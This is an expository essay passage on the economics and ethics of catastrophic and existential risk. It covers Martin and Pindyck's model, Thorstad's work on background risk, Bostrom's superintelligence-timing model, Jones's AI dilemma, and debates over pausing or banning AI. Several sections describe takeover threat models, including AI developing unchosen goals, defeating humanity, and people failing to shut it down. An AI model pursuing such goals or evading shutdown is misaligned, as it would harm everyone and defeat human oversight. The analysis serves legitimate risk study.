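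If η is above 1, the effect of being poorer is stronger, so background dangers raise willingness to pay. If η is 1, the effects cancel out. In the 2014 version of their paper, Martin and Pindyck give an example in which η is zero, so a unit of consumption is worth the same to everyone. Society would then pay 30 percent to avert a catastrophe that destroyed 60 percent of later consumption, but only 20 percent if another catastrophe was going to halve consumption anyway.

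The two-date example uses an η of 2, for which welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption and today's level is 1. If neither catastrophe is averted, later consumption is a quarter of today's, so total welfare is −1 − 4, or −5. Averting one raises later consumption to a half, and averting both raises it to 1. Giving up a share w at both dates divides welfare by 1 − w. The most that society would pay therefore satisfies

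One averted: −3 / (1 − w) = −5, so w = 40 percent

Both averted: −2 / (1 − w) = −5, so w = 60 percent

Society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, but 60 percent rather than 80 percent to avert both. This is because a further sacrifice is more painful for people who have already given up a large part of their consumption.

If society faces two identical catastrophes and averting each costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But welfare is −4.62 if society averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one.

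This problem hardly affects a programme as small as Shulman and Thornley's, which would take about 0.13 percent of American output a year. But small programmes can add up. Suppose there are hundreds of independent dangers, society would pay 2 percent of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 1.5 percent. Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should avert only 17 of them if η is 2, and only six if η is 4.

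### Which catastrophes to avert

To choose among catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert each willingness to pay, w, and each cost, τ, into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where the score is

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits add up, but the costs multiply.

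Their most surprising example has one large catastrophe and two smaller ones, with an η of 2. Society would pay up to half of its consumption to avert the large one, but averting it costs only a third of consumption. It would pay up to 37.5 percent to avert each smaller one, which costs 20 percent. This makes B equal to 1 and K equal to 0.5 for the large catastrophe, and B equal to 0.6 and K equal to 0.25 for each smaller one.

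| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

The best policy is to avert both smaller catastrophes and accept the large one, even though society should choose the large one if it could avert only one. Averting the two smaller ones takes 36 percent of consumption and has a total benefit of 1.2, while averting the large one takes 33 percent and has a benefit of 1. Averting all three would leave people with only 43 percent of their consumption.

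In general, society must compare every combination of catastrophes it could avert, which means 128 combinations for seven catastrophes. Dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the next can miss the best combination. In this example, that method would lead society to avert the large catastrophe and one smaller one, then stop, because averting the last one would lower the score.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using estimates they call speculative. Averting each danger passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But if η is 2, society should avert only a major epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The choice changes because Martin and Pindyck assume that a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and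 a higher η gives more weight to severe losses.

The rule also applies to partial measures, where its result differs from the advice to invest in every climate response. If each further cut in a risk takes the same share of remaining consumption, society should usually fund each project fully or not at all, with at most one project funded in part. Spreading money across projects makes more sense if each further cut is more expensive than the last, as Kousky and colleagues assume.

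### Catastrophes that kill

The catastrophes considered so far destroy consumption without killing anyone. Most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 percent chance of dying than to avoid a 5 percent fall in consumption. Martin and Pindyck therefore convert deaths into larger losses of consumption. If the value of a statistical life is six times lifetime consumption, killing a given share of the population is as bad as a percentage fall in consumption at least five times as large. A pandemic that killed 2 percent of people would count as a loss of 10 percent or more of consumption. Their later paper, *Averting Catastrophes That Kill*, builds deaths into the model itself.

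This conversion cannot apply to extinction. Even a catastrophe that killed 30 percent of people would count as a loss of 150 percent of consumption, which is impossible. The main model has a similar limitation, because welfare falls without bound as consumption approaches zero, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Its results therefore apply to catastrophes that leave survivors with some consumption.

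### When later dangers could also end everything

Other dangers can have the opposite effect if they threaten extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in every century.

If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so it is worth

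r × v/r = v

Removing the risk of extinction for this century is worth one century's value, whatever the risk. If the risk is 20 percent per century, removing it for this century is quite likely to save humanity, but only for an average of five centuries. If the risk is 0.2 percent, removing it is a hundred times less likely to save humanity, but the average future is a hundred times longer.

In a world of 10 billion people who each live for a century, v is 10 billion lives. That is an enormous benefit, but only a millionth of the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate. This does not affect Shulman and Thornley's case for their programme, which counts only people now alive, but it greatly weakens the argument that one generation should accept almost any hardship to make extinction slightly less likely. With a safe future of a billion years, giving up everything of value for 30 years would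 be worthwhile if it removed a risk of 1 in 33 million. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, the same sacrifice would have to cut this century's risk from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

The result depends on what happens later. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent under several assumptions that Thorstad considers.

| Assumption about the future | Value of the cut, in centuries like this one |
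|---|---|
| Risk and value stay constant | 0.1 |
| The tenth century is worth ten times as much, and so on | 0.5 |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times as much, and so on | 4.5 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after ten centuries | 2.8 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries | 160 |

Reducing extinction risk is far more valuable if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, disputes this hypothesis. It points out that people who think extinction is likely usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But even if a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care about everyone equally, it would have only 20 times as many people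 to protect, too small a change to explain a very large fall in risk.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more detailed argument for the hypothesis. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. The paper replies that his model treats consumption as the source of danger, when technology is the larger source, and that governments may spend too little on safety. The paper leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period.

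These objections make a rapid fall in risk doubtful, but they do not rule it out. Someone who gave only a 10 percent chance to the scenario in the last row of the table, and otherwise expected constant risk, would value the cut at about 16 centuries. The value stays close to a tenth of a century only for someone who is very confident that the risk will stay high.

Background dangers also matter when a programme addresses only one threat. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, revises an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its original level. On one of their models, which assumes humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, the programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. With a 20 percent risk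 of extinction from all causes in every century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, or to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century.

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. People who emphasise how many things could destroy humanity may therefore weaken the case for preventing any one of them, unless they also expect the danger to pass.

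### Why the two results differ

Other catastrophes make it more important to avert a given one in Martin and Pindyck's main model, but less important in Thorstad's. Both can be right because the models cover different kinds of catastrophe. A disaster that leaves survivors makes them poorer, so they have more need of whatever a safety programme protects. Extinction leaves no survivors, so it only shortens the future that an earlier success would have saved.

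Thorstad also values losses differently from Martin and Pindyck. Thorstad adds up the value of centuries, and a century counts for no more when others have been lost. Martin and Pindyck add up consumption in the same way in their example with an η of zero, and there too, background danger makes averting a catastrophe less valuable. Their usual result depends on the extra weight they give to losses that fall on poorer people.

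Willingness to pay is a share of what people have, whereas Thorstad's result is an absolute amount. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extinction this century. Removing that danger is worth half a century if the risk in each later century is 20 percent, and ten centuries if it is 1 percent. But in the first section's model, people should be willing to sacrifice 10 percent of all value in both cases, because later risks reduce both the benefit and the permanent sacrifice. Later risks therefore matter most when the sacrifice is temporary.

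A nuclear war would impoverish survivors and might also cause extinction. The threat of such a war is a reason to spend more on protecting food supplies, which survivors would badly need, but it also reduces the value of preventing extinction from some other cause.

Solutions can reinforce each other too. On Thorstad's formula, if the risk is 20 percent per century, halving it in every century adds the value of five centuries, while cutting it by 90 percent adds the value of 45. Further cuts are worth more because they protect a longer future. This favours measures that work against many dangers for a long time, if such measures exist.

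### Responses that create new dangers

The first section's model assumed that a response creates no new catastrophe. A measure that reduces one danger but increases another involves a risk-risk trade-off, the subject of *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. These new dangers often have known causes, unlike the bare possibilities in the many-gods objection, so people can estimate how likely they are.

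Let s be the chance that the response itself destroys everything. If this is independent of the original danger, acting is better than inaction when

(1 − d)(1 − s) > (1 − pf) / (1 − pf(1 − e))

The sacrifice d and the new danger s reduce expected value in the same way. A 1 percent chance of destroying everything is as bad as the certain loss of 1 percent of all value. If a response halves a 10 percent risk of extinction and creates no new danger, the acceptable sacrifice is 5.3 percent. If the response itself has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, the acceptable sacrifice falls to 2.3 percent. If the chance is above 5.3 percent, the response is not worth having even if it requires no sacrifice.

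Flood defences are a real case on a smaller scale. Kousky and colleagues report that levees encourage building behind them by making people feel safe. If the levees fail, the damage can be worse than it would have been without them. Protective measures can also interfere with each other. Before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, forecasters had expected the city's levees to hold and its pumps to limit flooding. The storm cut the power to the pumps, but nobody could have run them anyway because the operators had been evacuated.

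*High risk, low reward* notes that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on systems for deflecting asteroids, because military or mining uses could send an asteroid towards the Earth. Suppose the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid is one in a million per century. A system that eliminated this risk would still do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause extinction were higher than one in a million per century.

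With geoengineering, one catastrophe could trigger another. If a society relied on reflective particles to offset a large amount of warming, a war or pandemic that stopped the flights releasing them would also cause the climate to warm abruptly. The survivors would face both disasters at once, when they were least able to adapt.

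## Is doing nothing a safe default?

"Doing nothing" about a danger can mean opposite things, depending on who is deciding. If a government does nothing about superintelligence, companies go on developing it, but a company that does nothing never launches one. A ban is therefore a costly response if we start from the government's decision, and a way of leaving things as they are if we start from the company's.

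Doing nothing could mean letting AI development continue or not building it at all, and neither is safe. If development continues, AI might kill everyone. If it stops, people will go on dying of diseases and old age that a superintelligence might have cured, and will face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without its help.

### How a default can decide the argument

The choice of default matters because people usually expect whoever departs from it to prove their case. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that AI developers should convincingly show the risk to be small before they release a system. But someone who regards technological progress as the default can similarly demand that supporters of a ban show it will not cause millions of deaths by delaying medicine, or help a government take permanent control.

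Nobody can prove either claim at present. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions because each puts the burden of proof on the other. Comparing expected values avoids this, because the result is the same whichever option people call the default.

### Acts and omissions

There may still be a moral reason to treat the two courses differently. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, even if the result is the same. On this view, a company whose superintelligence destroyed humanity would have killed everyone, while a company that refused to launch one would only have let people die of existing causes.

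Bostrom (2026) argues in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that not building superintelligence is far from safe. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader said that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm, and that patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. The first reader answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation.

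The surgeon comparison is right in one respect, since a ban would go beyond declining to help and stop other people from developing cures. But an ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If the surgeon's method might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the operation could be justified even though the patient would die. The distinction between acts and omissions therefore counts against launching, at least while most people have not agreed to the risk. We can't determine from the distinction alone how much it counts, and a large enough benefit might outweigh it.

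### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play is safe. Bostrom compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year.

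His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only the interests of people now alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

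(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on the assumed medical gain. If people would gain only 20 years, for a total of 60, it falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6 percent and 66.7 percent, respectively.

The first section's model gives the same result. For a permanent ban that worked perfectly, the largest acceptable sacrifice would equal the risk, x. The ban would leave people with 40 years of life instead of 1,400, sacrificing 97 percent of the value of a successful launch, so it would be worth having only if the risk were higher than 97 percent.

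### Why totality adds nothing

The limit looks extreme because most people think extinction is much worse than a large number of deaths. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it consists of, and the people it kills would all have died anyway, an average of 40 years later.

Bostrom accepts this implication in a footnote, saying that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20 percent of people, and Parfit's distinction between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone loses its special importance.

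The argument from certainty also reverses, and now favors launching superintelligence. People now alive are practically certain to die without a medical breakthrough, so launching becomes a desperate remedy for an otherwise hopeless situation. This resembles the dead-anyway effect, in which a dying patient will pay almost anything for a small chance of a cure. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people would risk for it.

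### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after making the system safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the much lower rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With a life expectancy of 40 years, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent.

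Suppose that a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with about an 80 percent chance of success, which is also a loss of about two points. The gain from waiting is only slightly larger than the loss, so the best delay is eight months.

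The table gives the best delays in four versions of the model. Each version keeps the assumptions of the one to its left and adds another.

| Risk today | Yearly cut in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less in a longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
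| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80% | None | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

Long delays are best only if the risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is fast, people do not need to wait long, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves too little.

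Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the promised 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3 percent a year, it lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97 percent to about 44 percent. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour launching sooner, because people want the improvement to start.

The last column allows for the possibility that ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 30. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. But the adjustment is modest. In this version, if the risk of killing everyone is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, people should still launch when it reaches about 21 percent.

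The short delays also depend on the simplifying assumption that a constant 2.5 percent of people die each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. People with an average of 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that time. If about 0.8 to 1 percent of them die each year over the next decade, the best delay in the basic model for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The 97 percent limit doesn't change, because it depends only on life expectancy.

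### A short pause near the end

Bostrom also distinguishes the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easier problems.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for one year, and more slowly after that. If a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a 50 percent chance and five years for a 95 percent chance.

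Bostrom calculates that if people could also choose when AGI arrives, then in the 50 percent case they should reach it immediately and pause for 1.3 years afterwards. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy relies on the burst of safety progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements. If the most useful safety research has to be done before AGI arrives, hurrying would be a mistake.

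Tests could improve on a fixed date by letting people launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or move development to secret military projects. Computer hardware might improve during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast once the pause ends. Enforcing the pause could require a system of control that becomes totalitarian, or a temporary halt could turn into a permanent ban.

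A pause that becomes permanent is especially harmful in his model. Suppose that launching now has a 20 percent risk, and a one-year pause would halve it. Launching now gives people 1,120 years on average, and pausing gives them about 1,230. But if the pause becomes permanent, they get only 40. So the pause is worse than launching now if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of becoming permanent.

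### Future people

Critics object most strongly to Bostrom's 2026 model leaving out future generations. In its basic version, reducing a 20 percent risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. His 2003 estimate was 10 million years, and almost all of the difference comes from counting future generations.

A reader in the online discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If one had done so and lost, nobody alive today would exist, though on the person-affecting view that would not have been a loss to us.

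Bostrom replied that he does not consider this view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral outlook, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The reader answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to whether any exist.

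Philosophers are divided about the person-affecting view too. A standard objection is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. If parents can have either a child with a barely good life or a different child with a wonderful one, having the first child wrongs nobody, because that child would not otherwise exist. Many people find it hard to believe that this choice is permissible. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott notes that a growing number of philosophers accept that it is, and that others have developed person-affecting views that avoid this conclusion. Elliott then uses the problem to make a new objection.

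The answer changes even if people give future generations less than equal weight. Another reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and people now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

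### What people want

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but largely ignores their wishes. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but people who don't value very long lives would certainly accept much less risk than people who do. If extra years had no value to them and the launch would only make their remaining 40 years twice as good, they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If it would not improve those years either, they should accept no risk.

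Other readers mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and the world to remain one they can understand. Bostrom answers that concern for family may lead grandparents to want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but may lead younger people to want an earlier launch to save their parents and grandparents. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better.

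The reply about families works for relatives who are alive now, but no similar reply exists for the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom acknowledges that assessing this wish would require a separate analysis focused on existential risk.

### Who bears the risk

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström compares such a launch to a taxi driver jumping an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, although the driver in the example asks the passengers first.

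Häggström admits that medical consent does not transfer easily to decisions for a whole society, because almost no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is reasonable, but then the calculation cannot establish that a company has the right to impose the risk.

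The risk worth accepting also depends on how long a person has left to live. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

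This assumes they would share in the benefits. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit for humanity as a whole would still be about 77 percent. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years, so a gamble can be worthwhile on average even when most people have good reason to refuse it.

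One reader used Bostrom's footnote to point out that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade appalling. Anyone who gives any weight to future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

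Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model shows that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. The moral distinction between killing and allowing relies on the difference between acts and omissions, and its force here depends on whether launching a system that might kill everyone counts as merely allowing progress.

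Other people set much lower limits. Häggström cites Aaronson, who would accept at most a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. After 35 releases with a 2 percent risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### Are the medical gains real?

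The 1,400-year figure assumes that superintelligence could extend life that far and that people could not do so without it. Several readers pointed out that ordinary medical research might extend life too, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI. If there were an even chance that such research would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the limit would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

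Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent, a 50-year delay might carry no more risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. But he thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, and he does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is. One reader found the omission strange because the paper models so many other uncertainties in detail.

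Superintelligence could also make lives worse than death, for instance if a few people used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model treats every failure as immediate death. If some failures instead brought 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a success would be good, launching would be worthwhile only if the probability of success exceeded the probability of those failures by about three percentage points.

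### If AI brings wealth instead of longer lives

Before he calculated how much to spend on AI safety, the economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue using a technology that makes people richer but might end humanity. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction.

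A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so the 10 percent gain from AI justifies the risk. A 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so society should stop using AI immediately.

Even with a 1 percent yearly risk, society should eventually stop, because people value their lives more as they grow richer. How soon depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

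| η | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When η is 2, consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit. On Jones's figures, even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is in the United States today, which would justify a risk of at most about 14 percent.

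Jones's model includes future people, yet with an η of 1 it still supports a one-in-three risk of extinction. The size of the future cancels out, as it did in the first section's model, because giving up AI means giving up the extra growth forever, so future generations lose it too. If society could pause and get the same growth later, caution would require a much smaller sacrifice. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden's extension of the model, allows for pauses, and after a 2025 correction to its code, its results include some cases in which pausing is best.

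Jones is less cautious when AI also reduces mortality. Longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk, because both concern whether people live or die, so their value does not diminish as the value of extra consumption does. Large risks can then be worth taking even when η is 2 or more. People who expect AI to bring mainly wealth therefore have much less reason to take such risks than people who expect it to end ageing.

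## What does the argument imply for proposals to pause or ban advanced AI?

Some people think superintelligence would certainly kill everyone and want to ban it worldwide. Others think it might, and want to slow its development or prepare to slow it later. These groups disagree about how likely extinction is, how well each response would work, and what people would give up for it.

### Near-certain extinction and a global ban

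Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to describing a loss that is both total and certain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They also think someone will eventually build it unless governments step in. If both claims are right, extinction is almost certain without government intervention.

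Companies build an AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep humans alive, and they think humans would lose any conflict with it.

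They therefore propose a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and end all research that could lead to superintelligence. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train leading systems on tens of thousands of chips.

If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, the argument from certainty applies almost in full. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. A ban that halved a 99.5 percent risk of extinction would be better than doing nothing, even if it sacrificed 98 percent of everything people value.

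The actual sacrifice would be smaller. The thesis is about current techniques and understanding, so a ban could end once people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

### Risking a nuclear war to enforce the ban

In his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. He proposed accepting a chance of a partial catastrophe to avoid a total one.

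Whether this is a good trade depends on the probability of extinction without the ban. Suppose, for illustration, that strict enforcement would halve the risk of extinction from AI but add a 10 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war that would kill 60 percent of people. For someone who counts only people now alive, the added risk of war is as bad as losing 6 percent of them. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if the risk of extinction from AI without the ban is above about 11 percent.

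The threshold is far lower for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. On Ord's estimates, only about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would permanently end humanity's prospects, so a 10 percent chance of war would reduce the future's expected value by about 0.2 percent. Enforcement would be worthwhile if the risk from AI were above about 0.4 percent.

One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong called the matter "ultimately a question of probabilities". The reader thought almost everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 percent, and everyone would want to fight the machines if it were 50 percent or more. This view fits the first calculation but not the second, in which a 1 percent risk is enough.

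Both thresholds assume that enforcement would halve the danger. If enforcement caused a war, survivors who later rebuilt could still develop superintelligence. Von Neumann's mistaken certainty that nuclear war was coming is also a warning against starting a war to prevent a predicted disaster.

### When extinction is only probable

Mowshowitz, who would add "probably" to the book's title, still thinks the best course is for everyone to agree not to build superintelligence until they are much better prepared. But he isn't convinced that only a treaty banning frontier AI can save humanity. He wants governments to develop the ability to negotiate and enforce such a treaty in case they need it.

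Another reviewer of the book puts the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. He reaches this figure by multiplying the chances that each of five safeguards fails, given that the earlier ones have failed:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The five numbers are, in order, the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training doesn't make them safe, that better methods don't either, that people fail to shut AI down after a near miss, and that the AI can then defeat humanity.

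Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If every input were 0.8, the result would be about 33 percent, and at 0.9 it would be 59 percent. The reviewer still considers the situation dire and wants much more research on making AI safe, but he objects to treating everything except a ban as futile.

Kraus also thinks the case for near-certainty depends on unsettled questions about how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds superintelligence. For example, researchers might use weaker AI to make stronger AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

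Doubts like these affect the case for a ban as well as p. Collier argues that the proposed ban follows from the book's beliefs that one AI will become superintelligent very quickly, that other systems won't be able to monitor or counter it, and that people will get only one attempt at making it safe. If AI instead improves gradually, researchers can learn from weaker systems and correct mistakes. Collier adds that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's position rejects valuable work in favour of limits on chips that governments could not impose and that would wreck the world economy if they did. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument does not need AI to improve so suddenly.

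So someone who becomes less certain of extinction often also comes to see other measures as more likely to work, which is a second reason to doubt the ban. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban would remove 90 percent of the risk and sacrifice 5 percent of value, while a package of moderate measures would remove 50 percent and sacrifice 0.5 percent. The table shows the expected value of each option if a full future is worth 1.

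| Risk of extinction if nobody acts | Do nothing | Moderate measures | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.502 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.941 |
| 2.6% | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.948 |

The ban is better than doing nothing only if the risk is above about 5.5 percent, so at 2.6 percent it is worse. It is the best of the three options only if the risk is above about 11 percent.

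### Is a 10 percent chance enough?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a ban without assuming that extinction is nearly certain. They say that accepting "even a 10% chance of extinction" would be inconsistent with how people manage other dangers, such as nuclear power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and consider a much higher risk plausible.

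Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI, but the agreement would restrict research that might lead to superintelligence.

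A 10 percent risk is extraordinary by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for instance, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But a government that bans superintelligence at home cannot be confident that nobody else will build it, so a ban is less certain to remove the danger than grounding an unsafe aircraft.

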